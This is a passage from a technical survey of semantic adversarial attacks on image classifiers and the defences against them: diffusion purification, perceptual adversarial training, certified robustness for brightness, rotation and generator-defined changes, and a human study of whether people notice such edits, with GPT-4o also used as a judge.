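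Nie and colleagues' test on faces suggests that attributes survive too. They purified CelebA-HQ pictures with t* = 0.5, which gives the noise more than three times the picture's weight in the mixture. A classifier could still tell whether unattacked faces wore glasses in 93.77% of cases. DiffPure will therefore probably keep glasses that an attacker adds to a face. But most of SemanticAdv's success came from a hidden pattern rather than the named attribute, and purification might remove that pattern while keeping the glasses. The SemDiff study tested JPEG compression and feature squeezing but no diffusion purifier, so the argument still lacks a direct test for attribute attacks.

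Nie and colleagues say that their purifier, DiffPure, can't defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. It may therefore not turn a purple frog green again, even though it pulls images towards its training data.

Chen and Lu tested this sensitivity by recolouring ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 others. Recolouring reduced accuracy about twice as much with three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, as with Chen and Lu's own purifier, which doesn't use diffusion. They attribute the difference to training. Developers often train classifiers on pictures with randomly shifted colours, but avoid such pictures when training diffusion models so that the models don't generate them. A diffusion purifier therefore moves an oddly coloured picture towards the nearest training data, which may not show the same object.

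### Results against semantic attacks

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. They made adversarial images using a ViT-B and tested them on one of the adversarially trained Inception networks from 2018, with and without DiffPure cleaning the images first. DiffPure more than doubled the errors on clean images, and the last two columns subtract these errors.

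| Attack | Errors without DiffPure | Errors with DiffPure | Added by attack, without DiffPure | Added by attack, with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 15.4% | – | – |
| Hue shift | 25.7% | 39.8% | 18.9 | 24.4 |
| cAdv | 19.9% | 32.9% | 13.1 | 17.5 |
| ColorFool | 17.8% | 33.8% | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 27.4% | 39.6% | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | 32.1% | 27.4% | 25.3 | 12.0 |
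| ACA | 59.8% | 63.7% | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| APA, stronger version | 72.5% | 71.2% | 65.7 | 55.8 |

DiffPure made all four colour attacks more successful, even after allowing for the errors it causes on clean pictures. The argument from natural images would explain why purification didn't help, but not why it made things worse. Yuan and colleagues suggest, based on simpler filters, that such defences lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so a recoloured picture that was only just classified correctly is now misclassified. Chen and Lu's finding that diffusion purifiers handle unusual colours badly would also explain it.

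Part of DiffPure's small apparent benefit against the two latent-code attacks, ACA and APA, arises because the network misclassifies more clean images when DiffPure is used, which leaves fewer for the attacks to spoil. Assuming that images misclassified without an attack stay misclassified under attack, ACA fools the network on about 57% of the remaining images with or without DiffPure. For APA, DiffPure lowers the share from about 70% to 66%.

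Purification clearly worked in one case, roughly halving the effect of Diff-PGD, which adds bounded noise to the pixels and then has a diffusion model redraw the picture. It was nearly as effective against tAdv, a texture-changing attack, reducing the errors the attack added from 10.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Both results fit the idea that purification removes fine structure and leaves broad changes alone.

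Purification also partly works against StAdv, which bends pictures. In Nie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 kept 55.0% accuracy under StAdv when DiffPure cleaned the images first, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on L-infinity noise. StAdv doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, but it makes small local distortions, which a denoiser can correct more easily than a change to a whole object's colour.

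None of the attackers in Jiang and colleagues' test accounted for the purifier. An attacker who optimised colours or latent codes through a stand-in purifier, as PGDTransfer does with pixels, would probably do even better.

### Purifiers seldom restore the original

Purification usually doesn't bring back the original picture. Chen and Lu ran unattacked ImageNet photographs through DiffPure and measured a PSNR of 25.5 decibels between input and output, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 13.5 steps out of 255. This is more than three times the largest change that the usual ImageNet limit allows an attacker. The textures of a kiwi, a loaf of bread and a strawberry changed visibly.

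Hanrui Wang and colleagues studied the same question for individual pixel values. They added five random patterns of plus and minus 16/255 to a picture, purified each version ten times, and compared the averages with the purified original. If the purifier had removed the patterns, the outputs would have matched to within 2/255, but they matched at relatively few places. At many others, the output moved in one consistent direction whichever way the input had moved. They conclude that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation instead of reversing it.

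Part of this pattern could come from the measurement. All five comparisons use the same baseline, so for a purifier with random output, any chance error in the baseline shifts all five results the same way. The test patterns were also random, not adversarial. The PSNR figure is more direct evidence that DiffPure replaces the picture with a similar one. The replacement only has to keep the right label for a classifier, but a purifier that changes an image this much can introduce new errors.

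### Aiming at the frequencies that attacks use

In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to make purification less destructive by finding which frequencies adversarial attacks change. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad, low-frequency ones that span the picture to fine, high-frequency ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). When they plotted average magnitude against frequency, clean and attacked images agreed at low and middle frequencies and diverged at high ones. Common pixel attacks all concentrated their changes in the high frequencies, although their exact spectra differed.

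Colour attacks, by contrast, seem to make mainly low-frequency changes. Bhattad and colleagues describe cAdv's changes as locally smooth and relatively low-frequency, and Yuan and colleagues write that colour attacks produce no significant high-frequency noise.

MANI-Pure intervenes twice. Before adding noise, it divides the input's frequencies into bands, measures the average magnitude Mᵢ of each, and gives it the weight

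wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + ε₀)

where γ sets how sharply the weights differ and ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weak bands, which are mostly the fine ones, get the largest weights. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map with one value per pixel, and MANI-Pure multiplies the noise by this map.

The other intervention, a technique called FreqPure from earlier work, follows every denoising step. It takes the low-frequency magnitudes from the input and the rest from the picture that the model is generating:

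A_new = H(A_input) + (1 − H)(A_generated)

Here H is a filter that keeps only low frequencies. FreqPure also keeps the low-frequency phases close to those of the input.

Taken literally, the published formula for the noise map controls where in the picture the noise falls, not which frequencies it covers, so the map is less selective than its description suggests. Multiplying independent pixel noise by any fixed map makes the noise stronger in some places and weaker in others, but on average its power stays equal at all frequencies. The actual frequency targeting comes from FreqPure.

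Huang and colleagues tested these defences on CIFAR-10, with CLIP as the classifier and AutoAttack limited to 8/255. Accuracy was 85.35% with DiffPure, 90.82% with FreqPure and 92.19% with the full MANI-Pure, which suggests that preserving low frequencies, as FreqPure does, accounts for most of the improvement. MANI-Pure lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.59 percentage points.

These robust accuracies are probably too high. The figure for DiffPure is almost 15 points above the one in its original paper. The classifiers differ, but the attack may also have been weaker. Huang and colleagues used the standard version of AutoAttack instead of the one designed for defences that use randomness.

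MANI-Pure was tested only against pixel-bounded attacks, but its formula shows how it would handle a broad change of colour. The lowest frequency of each colour channel is its average value, and FreqPure copies that value from the input at every step. A uniform red shift would therefore pass through MANI-Pure intact, as would most of a smooth repainting. For the same reason, MANI-Pure should at least do less damage than DiffPure to unaltered pictures with unusual colours.

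A frequency-targeted purifier could still weaken semantic attacks that depend partly on fine detail, as SemDiff's losses under JPEG compression suggest some of its images do. But attackers can adapt by moving their changes to lower frequencies, even within a pixel limit. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports three attacks on images that AI agents process. One was made without knowledge of the defence. The other two, an ordinary pixel perturbation and a low-frequency one, were made by an attacker who knew it. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% under the first attack and 8.3% when the worst result across all three counted. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from the low-frequency attack.

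A defender could instead add low-frequency noise, such as random tints over large areas. To hide a red shift of 25.5 steps in the average of 50,176 values, ordinary pixel noise would need a typical size of about 5,700 steps, more than 22 times the full range of a pixel. Random tints could hide the shift without destroying the outlines, but the diffusion model would then have to predict the colours from the shapes. It might give a repainted lorry a plausible colour, but it could also colour a lemon green, making it look like a lime.

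## Training and certifying models against semantic changes

Purification tries to repair the image without changing the classifier. Other defences focus on the classifier, either by training it on altered images or by proving that certain alterations cannot change its prediction.

### Replacing the pixel norm with a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept the structure of standard adversarial training but measured the attacker's changes differently. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), solves

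min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over d(x′, x) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with LPIPS in place of the pixel norm:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) consists of a neural network's internal activations for image x, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. The activations can come from the classifier being trained or from a separate AlexNet network.

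PGD is awkward to use here because an image that exceeds an LPIPS limit has no simple projection back inside it. The paper's main attack therefore maximises the loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x′, x) − ε), which is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. Training uses a faster version that sometimes exceeds the limit.

To test whether LPIPS reflects what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowd workers an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of workers who noticed the change. Because the correlation is between averages, it shows that LPIPS ranks types of attack well but doesn't establish that it is reliable for every image.

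LPIPS also gives similar distances to different attacks that are about equally visible, while Lp norms give very different ones. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover both recolouring and noise, but an Lp limit loose enough to include recolouring would also allow very heavy noise.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, changes to JPEG coefficients, StAdv (which bends the picture) and ReColorAdv (which recolours it).

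| Training | Original images | L-infinity noise | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| On L-infinity noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| On L2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| On ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

PAT did far better than the alternatives against the five attacks combined, although it trained on none of them. Its biggest gain was on warped images. Against recolouring, it was 7.6 percentage points better than training on L-infinity noise but well behind training on recolouring itself. On CIFAR-10, however, PAT had 71.0% accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for the model trained on recolouring.

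These gains came with a 16.5-point drop in accuracy on original ImageNet-100 images, and the paper's own perceptual attack still reduced PAT's accuracy to 2.4%. PAT also trains classifiers only against changes that people would hardly notice. That covers ReColorAdv, which keeps colours close to the original, but not repainting a red car blue. A limit loose enough to include the blue car would probably also include pictures that no longer show a car, and training on those would teach the classifier wrong labels.

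### Attacks kept out of training

A defence that has trained on an attack tends to look better than it would against a new one. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. They are L1 noise, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The score for an attack A is

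UAR(A) = 100 · Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ)

where both sums run over six attack strengths εₖ. Acc is the accuracy of the model under test, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack achieved. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as one whose developers knew what was coming.

An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 14.0 over the six unforeseen attacks. Training on L-infinity noise with a limit of 4/255 raised the average to 42.3. Increasing the limit to 16/255 improved the score against L-infinity noise from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average on the unforeseen attacks to 37.5. A developer who tested only L-infinity noise would therefore have chosen the model with the lower average on the unforeseen attacks. Training on L2 noise did best, with an average of 50.7.

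The benchmark covers only part of the problem. Its fog and snow are computer-generated overlays, and none of its attacks repaints an object or changes a facial attribute. At the highest strengths, some of the images may also confuse people.

### Training on a generator's pictures

A generator can supply changes that are hard to express as a distance. As the 2019 experiments on faces showed, an attacker can also adapt the generator to the classifier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*, therefore train the attacker and the classifier together. Their method, PUAT, solves

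min over C of [ L_nat(C) + λ · max over A of L_adv(C, A) ]

Here C is the classifier, L_nat is its loss on real photographs and L_adv is its loss on adversarial pictures x′ = G(A(z, y), y). The generator G turns random noise z into a picture of class y, and the attacker A is a small network that alters the noise so that C misclassifies the picture. A discriminator trains G to generate realistic pictures that match their labels. The attacker adapts as the classifier changes, but it can only produce pictures that G can generate. The tested version of PUAT also trains the classifier on ordinary adversarial examples with bounded pixel changes.

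The word "provable" in the title refers to the trade-off between accuracy on clean and on attacked images. Lilin Zhang and colleagues argue that, with unlimited labelled data and perfect optimisation, the same classifier is best for both. The intuition is that if every adversarial image is a natural image with the right label, a classifier that is right about all natural images is also right about the adversarial ones. The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular image or trained network.

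The experiments used few labels; on CIFAR-10, only 4,000 of the 50,000 training images had them. TRADES in the table, a form of adversarial training, used only the labelled images. RST also used the unlabelled ones, with labels predicted by another classifier. The last column shows accuracy under Song and colleagues' 2018 GAN attack.

| Training | Original images | AutoAttack | GAN attack |
|---|---|---|---|
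| Ordinary | 80.21% | 0.0% | 50.71% |
| TRADES | 55.27% | 26.77% | 64.64% |
| RST | 71.80% | 41.81% | 89.01% |
| PUAT | 83.02% | 43.74% | 92.55% |

PUAT has the highest accuracy in every column, but the GAN attack is a weak test. All three defended classifiers did better on the attack's pictures than on ordinary test photographs, so the pictures must have been fairly easy to classify. RST reached 89.01% without training on generated pictures.

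On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, PUAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.37%, compared with 43.74% for RST and 47.26% for DMAT, which does adversarial training on images from a diffusion model. This contradicts the paper's claim that PUAT beats every other defence against pixel-bounded attacks in all cases. PUAT's accuracy on SVHN was 59.19% under PGD, so PGD evidently missed many errors that AutoAttack found.

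More recent work uses a diffusion model as part of the classifier. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, add noise to an image, pass it once through a frozen diffusion network and train a small classifier on the network's internal features. On ImageNet, one version was 61.9% accurate on clean images and 46.3% under ten steps of PGD, without adversarial training.

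Some of Yagoda and colleagues' other figures are hard to believe. One CIFAR-10 model kept 44.38% accuracy under APGD, a variant of PGD, but 56% under AutoAttack, which includes APGD and should therefore reduce accuracy at least as much. They also tested only pixel-bounded attacks, so it is unclear whether features from a model that has learned what natural images look like help against semantic changes.

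### Guarantees for changes with a few parameters

Ordinary randomised smoothing certifies only small changes because it treats every pixel value as something the attacker can adjust separately. An attacker who changes the brightness of a whole picture adjusts just one number. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, add the random noise to that number instead. If φ(x, α) is image x after a transformation with parameter α, the smoothed classifier is

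g(x) = the label y with the highest average of p(y | φ(x, ε)) over random ε

The proof is simplest when making two changes in a row is equivalent to making one combined change:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β)

Brightness has this property, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. The attacker's change then only moves the centre of the random brightness values over which the classifier averages. If those values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the formula for ordinary smoothing guarantees the answer against any brightness shift b with

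|b| < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

With σ = 0.2 and average probabilities of 99% and 1% for the top two labels, the guarantee covers any shift up to about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.4 in every value of a 224×224 colour image has an L2 length of about 155, more than 130 times the radius of 1.16 in the earlier smoothing example.

Two hue shifts in a row also equal a single shift, because hue is a position on a wheel. A defender could average the classifier's outputs over all hue shifts, weighted equally. An image and any hue-shifted copy of it would then produce the same set of pictures, and so the same average. But the classifier could no longer tell a lemon from a lime by hue. Saturation shifts don't always add up in this way, because the 2018 hue-shift attack clips saturation at 0 and 1, and a later shift can't restore the lost values. The main experiments in the TSS paper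 include neither hue nor saturation.

Rotation needs a longer proof. A computer has to estimate new pixel values when it rotates a picture, so two turns of 15° give a slightly different image from one turn of 30°. TSS rotates the image to many closely spaced angles α₁, α₂, … and applies ordinary pixel smoothing to each copy. The whole range of angles is safe if every copy gets the correct label and

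max over α of [ min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖₂ ] < R

where R is the smallest certified radius among the copies. Every possible rotation then lies within the certified radius of some copy. Linyi Li and colleagues derive an upper limit for the left-hand side, so they don't have to check infinitely many angles.

The evaluation used 500 images from each dataset. An image counts as "certified" in the table if the classifier labelled it correctly and TSS proved that no change in the range could alter that label. The last column shows how an ordinary network performed under the strongest attack tried within the same range.

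| Change | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and contrast, TSS gives a guarantee on most images where an ordinary network fails. Its results for rotation and scaling on ImageNet are weaker. Under the scaling attack, the TSS classifier was right on 36.4% of images, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary network, so the defender gets a proof but loses accuracy. The proof is statistical, because TSS estimates the average probabilities from thousands of random samples, with a 0.1% risk of error.

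### Guarantees for changes drawn by a generator

No simple formula describes fog or a closed eye. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, let a generator define such changes. Their framework, GCERT, finds a latent code z for the image and moves it in one direction v:

x′ = G(z + t · v), with t between 0 and a chosen maximum

All the altered pictures then correspond to a single line segment in the latent space. If the generator and the classifier use only piecewise linear functions, they turn the segment into a chain of straight pieces, and a verifier can check each piece exactly, without random smoothing. For larger networks, GCERT uses an approximate verifier, which never certifies a segment that contains an error but may reject a safe one.

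GCERT finds directions that change one thing at a time by calculating how each pixel responds to each latent value and separating the responses into independent directions. To change the eyes, it keeps only directions that leave the rest of the face unchanged. It makes weather changes with a separate generator for each kind of weather, and their strength can be adjusted.

Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues certified a network that chooses a steering angle from dashcam pictures. The table shows the share of 500 pictures for which the verifier proved the decision would stay the same.

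| Weather | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

The network may still be safe on some of the other pictures, because the verifier was approximate.

For face verification, they calculated what share of each segment leaves the decision unchanged. Over 100 pairs of faces, the share was between 95.0% and 98.1% for hair colour, and between 60.3% and 69.7% for opening or closing the eyes or adding glasses. If 95% of the hair colours on a segment are safe, an attacker can still use one of the remaining 5%, so these figures are not the share of faces with a guarantee.

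GCERT's proofs cover only the generator's version of fog, so real fog could still change the steering angle. They also start from the generator's reproduction of the photograph, which may differ slightly from the original. Each proof covers only one direction, so it doesn't cover an attack that changes hair and eyes together.

All of these defences require someone to specify the possible changes in advance. PAT specifies them with a distance, TSS with a formula, and PUAT and GCERT with a generator. An attacker can look for a change that the specification leaves out, and a proof about brightness or fog does not protect against other changes.

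### Whether better classifiers would solve the problem

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that semantic attacks merely find ordinary mistakes. A natural-looking picture could turn up in the test set, so a classifier that gets it wrong has failed to generalise from its training data. If this is right, there may be no need to list the changes. Anything that lowers the ordinary error rate should help, including more data and, by extension, larger models.

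Their definition of such a mistake excludes pictures that have really changed class. The classifier's answer must be wrong while the original label y is still the most probable one:

f(x′) ≠ y, but p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′

To find these pictures, they trained a separate decoder for each class and searched for a small change ζ to the latent code that raised the classifier's loss:

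max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y )

Stutz and colleagues did this for classifiers trained on between 250 and 40,000 images. On a synthetic set of letters in 1,000 fonts and on handwritten characters, both the attack's success rate and the test error fell as the training set grew. The link was weaker on pictures of clothing, which they attribute to decoders that produced less realistic images. The success of ordinary pixel attacks barely depended on the test error, except for adversarially trained networks.

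Training classifiers on the pictures that the search had found clearly reduced test error on the synthetic letters, but the benefit shrank as the decoders became less accurate and largely disappeared on clothing. On ImageNet-100, training on recolouring also helped, raising accuracy on original images from 89.1% to 90.1%, while training on L-infinity noise lowered it to 81.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, training on recolouring lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

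The main objection is that test error is an average, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the natural-looking variants of a picture, and the attacker tries variants at random. The chance of finding an error within k tries is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 63% for 100 tries and over 99.99% for 1,000. If a better classifier halves the error rate to 0.5%, the attacker still succeeds 99.3% of the time with 1,000 tries. Lower average error stops a patient attacker only if it removes the errors around a picture almost completely.

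Semantic changes optimised to fool a classifier can do far more damage than random ones. The 2018 hue-shift attack caused far more errors with a full search than with a single random shift. Kang and colleagues found that random fog and snow had little effect on classifiers, but that optimised versions caused confident errors. Light snow with optimised flakes did more harm than heavy random snow. ReColorAdv reduced the ordinary ImageNet-100 network's accuracy from 89.1% to 2.4%.

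The objection doesn't refute the experiments with letters and handwriting, because they also used a search, and more training data made that search less successful. But the handwriting decoders had only ten latent numbers, whereas the latent codes in diffusion attacks have thousands, which gives an attacker more chances to find a rare error.

The lighting attacks on CLIP from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on whether larger models are more robust. The lamp attack hurt the largest of the four models far less than the others, which would fit if the errors were failures to generalise. But the projected triangle of light, which looks less like anything in ordinary photographs, hurt the largest model almost as much as the smallest. The models also differed in their training data, so size may not explain the differences between them. Both attacks searched over only a few properties of the light,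 so a large model could still fail against a diffusion attack that can adjust thousands of numbers.

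## Do people notice the changes?

The stricter definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires that people don't notice the change. Fazlija and colleagues, who proposed this definition, used SCOOTER, a study with 346 participants, to test whether six attacks meet it. The 2018 hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool change colours. The other three attacks use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA alter a photograph's latent code, and AdvPP samples a new version of the photograph.

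### How AdvPP works

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an attack as drawing a random picture x from the distribution

p(x) ∝ exp( −c · f(x, ỹ) ) · p_near(x)

Here f is the classifier's loss for a wrong label ỹ, so the first factor favours pictures that the classifier labels ỹ. The second factor, p_near, favours pictures that resemble the original. If p_near is a bell curve centred on the original, the formula describes an ordinary attack that penalises the squared L2 distance. AdvPP replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model fine-tuned on that one photograph, so a picture counts as near if it is a plausible variation of the photograph under the model.

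At each of T denoising steps, the attack shifts the average of the next state by

−(c/T) · Σ · ∇f(x̂₀, ỹ)

where Σ is the variance of the fresh noise and x̂₀ the model's current guess at the finished picture. The number c sets how strongly the classifier steers the result. Raising it from 5 to 20 increased success against an ordinary ResNet-50 from 84.5% to 91.3%, but it also made the altered pictures easier to spot.

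### Pictures and raters

Each attack in SCOOTER tried to alter the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The target model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that showed a single ImageNet object and that the model classified correctly with high confidence. If a photograph had watermarks, filters or other visible editing, they cropped or replaced it.

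They recruited raters through Prolific, an online service for paid studies, with a separate group for each attack. Raters first had to read five colour-vision plates correctly and find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks, such as a picture containing an instruction to choose a particular answer. They excluded raters who failed two. Of the 128 people invited for the hue-shift experiment, 17 failed the colour-vision test, 16 the comprehension test and 5 the attention checks. Another 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74.

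Each remaining rater saw 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time in random order, and scored each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The pictures were chosen at random, so a rater might not see both versions of the same photograph.

Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (*How Real Is Real?*, 2024) had planned to recruit 690 people per attack, enough for about ten ratings of every picture. The final groups of 50 to 74 people give a stable average for each attack, but many pictures received only two or three ratings.

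### Testing whether two averages are the same

A standard significance test looks for a difference between two averages. If it finds none, the averages may be the same, or the study may have been too small to tell them apart. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let d be the average rating of real pictures minus that of altered ones. The researchers choose a margin, here 0.2 points, and try to reject two hypotheses: that d is at least 0.2, and that d is at most −0.2. In simplified form, they compute

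t_upper = (d − 0.2) / SE and t_lower = (d + 0.2) / SE

where SE is the standard error of d. They can call the two sets equivalent only if t_upper is clearly negative and t_lower clearly positive. Fazlija and colleagues estimated d and its standard error with a model that allows for differences between raters and between pictures.

To choose the margin, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of the first three experiments. The average rating of real photographs in these groups was always within 0.2 of the average across all raters. The margin therefore reflects normal variation between groups of raters, not evidence about how large a difference must be to matter to a viewer.

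### All six attacks were noticeable

None of the attacks passed the equivalence test, but an attack would also fail if the test had too few raters. The size of the gaps is much stronger evidence that people could see a difference.

| Attack | Success against the robust ResNet-50 | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
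| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The gaps are 5 to 14 times the margin. Even AdvPP's pictures, the least conspicuous, averaged a rating between "unsure" and "probably modified".

The visible signs of editing differed between attacks. Natural Color Fool often put strong colours across the whole picture, cAdv left distinct patches, and the hue shift tended towards grey. DiffAttack smoothed textures unnaturally and garbled written text. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed backgrounds, while ACA often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

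AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the real photographs. The two groups shown these attacks rated real pictures lower than the other four groups did, and took about 23 minutes on average instead of 18 or 19. Because a rating depends on the other pictures in the session, the gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures is a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of altered pictures alone. The hue shift looks slightly less conspicuous than ACA when only the ratings of altered pictures are compared, but more conspicuous when the gaps are compared.

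Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, with 50 more raters. It uses several other networks to prepare its pictures and looks for the smallest change that works. Its gap was 1.01 points, slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but only 3.6% of its pictures fooled the target classifier.

In their figures for seven attacks, the rank correlation between the success rate and the gap is 0.82, so the more successful attacks tended to be more visible. They nevertheless conclude that an attack's success rate doesn't correlate with how noticeable it is. Seven attacks are too few to establish whether the two are related, and DiffAttack and ACA had similar success rates but clearly different gaps.

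### How much the adversarial training helped

The low success rates are surprising because adversarially trained models had done badly against hue shifts and AdvDiffuser in earlier tests. In SCOOTER, the robust ResNet-50 resisted 92% of AdvPP's attempts, 86% of the hue shifts, 69% of cAdv's attempts and more than half of those by DiffAttack and ACA. Only Natural Color Fool succeeded about as often as it does against ordinary networks.

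The training probably explains part of the low success rate. At the same steering strength of 5, AdvPP had fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 84.5% of pictures, compared with 8.1% here. But the choice of photographs also made the attacks harder, since these were among the easiest pictures for the model to classify. Hsiung and colleagues' ten-step search over hue alone made their adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassify 39% of the ImageNet pictures it had originally classified correctly. In SCOOTER, up to 1,000 tries over both hue and saturation succeeded on only 14.2% of pictures.

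Attacking an ordinary network directly on the same photographs would have separated the two effects, but Fazlija and colleagues didn't do this. They ran the attacks with settings from the original papers or code, most of which were chosen for ordinary networks. An attacker who knew the network was robust could use stronger settings, but the changes would probably be more visible.

### Automatic scores and GPT-4o as judges

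To compare automatic scores with human ratings, Fazlija and colleagues computed eight measures of realism for each attack. The best attack on each measure received five points and the worst received none. They also gave every picture to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, with instructions based on those for the human raters.

| Attack | Human gap | Points from eight automatic measures | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Average GPT-4o rating | Altered pictures GPT-4o rated as modified |
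|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 1.98 | 21 | 1,329 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 19 | 548 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 2.72 | 31 | 147 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 21 | 696 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 17 | 1,865 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 11 | 793 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

Natural Color Fool scored far better than the other attacks on the automatic measures, although people found it the easiest to spot. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps in the human tests, ranked last on the automatic measures.

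The Fréchet distance uses the same formula as FID, but with features from a newer network. Its ranking is flawed because the score tends to be too high for small sets. A few hundred pictures are not enough to estimate how so many features vary together. Natural Color Fool scored 147 with about 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP scored 1,865 with only 241, so part of the difference comes from the number of pictures.

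On a kernel-based distance, which depends much less on the size of the image sets, AdvPP (0.049) scored better than Natural Color Fool (0.067), which matches the raters' judgments. But cAdv (0.074) also scored far better than DiffAttack (0.408), whose changes people found less obvious. Correcting for the size of the sets therefore wouldn't make these scores reliable.

Measures that score each picture separately avoid the problem of set size. Fazlija and colleagues compared the human ratings with 15 measures of how far each altered picture is from its original, including LPIPS and PSNR. TOPIQ, a recent measure of image quality, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack and 0.10 for AdvPP, and slightly negative for cAdv.

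With only two or three ratings per picture, random variation in the ratings would weaken such correlations. That may explain some of the low values, but not AdvPP's, because its few pictures received about ten ratings each. A good FID or LPIPS score in an attack paper is therefore very weak evidence that people would not notice the change.

GPT-4o did better, ordering the attacks almost as people did, except that it rated DiffAttack lowest. It recognised 95.8% of the real photographs as real, but it also judged most of AdvPP's pictures to be real, while human raters on average leaned towards "modified". Rating all 2,966 pictures for one attack would cost about $5 with GPT-4o, compared with about £215 for a group of human raters. GPT-4o is therefore useful for a first check, but a picture that passes may still look wrong to people.

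### Suspicious viewers and a difficult victim

The raters probably noticed more edits than someone casually scrolling through photographs would, because they were looking for them. They had studied examples of filters, recolouring and distortion. Half the pictures in the main task were altered, all by the same attack, which gave the raters a chance to learn its typical traces.

Some of the traces may not come from the attack. DiffAttack produced pictures of 224×224 pixels and AdvPP pictures of 256×256, while the real photographs mostly kept their original dimensions. People could have recognised some of the altered pictures by their square shape or low resolution. Diffusion models also don't reproduce photographs exactly, so including photographs reproduced without an attack would have shown how much of the gap came from the generator.

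An attack has to change an image more to fool a robust classifier. Fazlija and colleagues note that the recolouring by cAdv and Natural Color Fool was more prominent than in the original papers' examples. They suggest that the robust classifier may be the reason, or that the original examples were chosen because they looked good.
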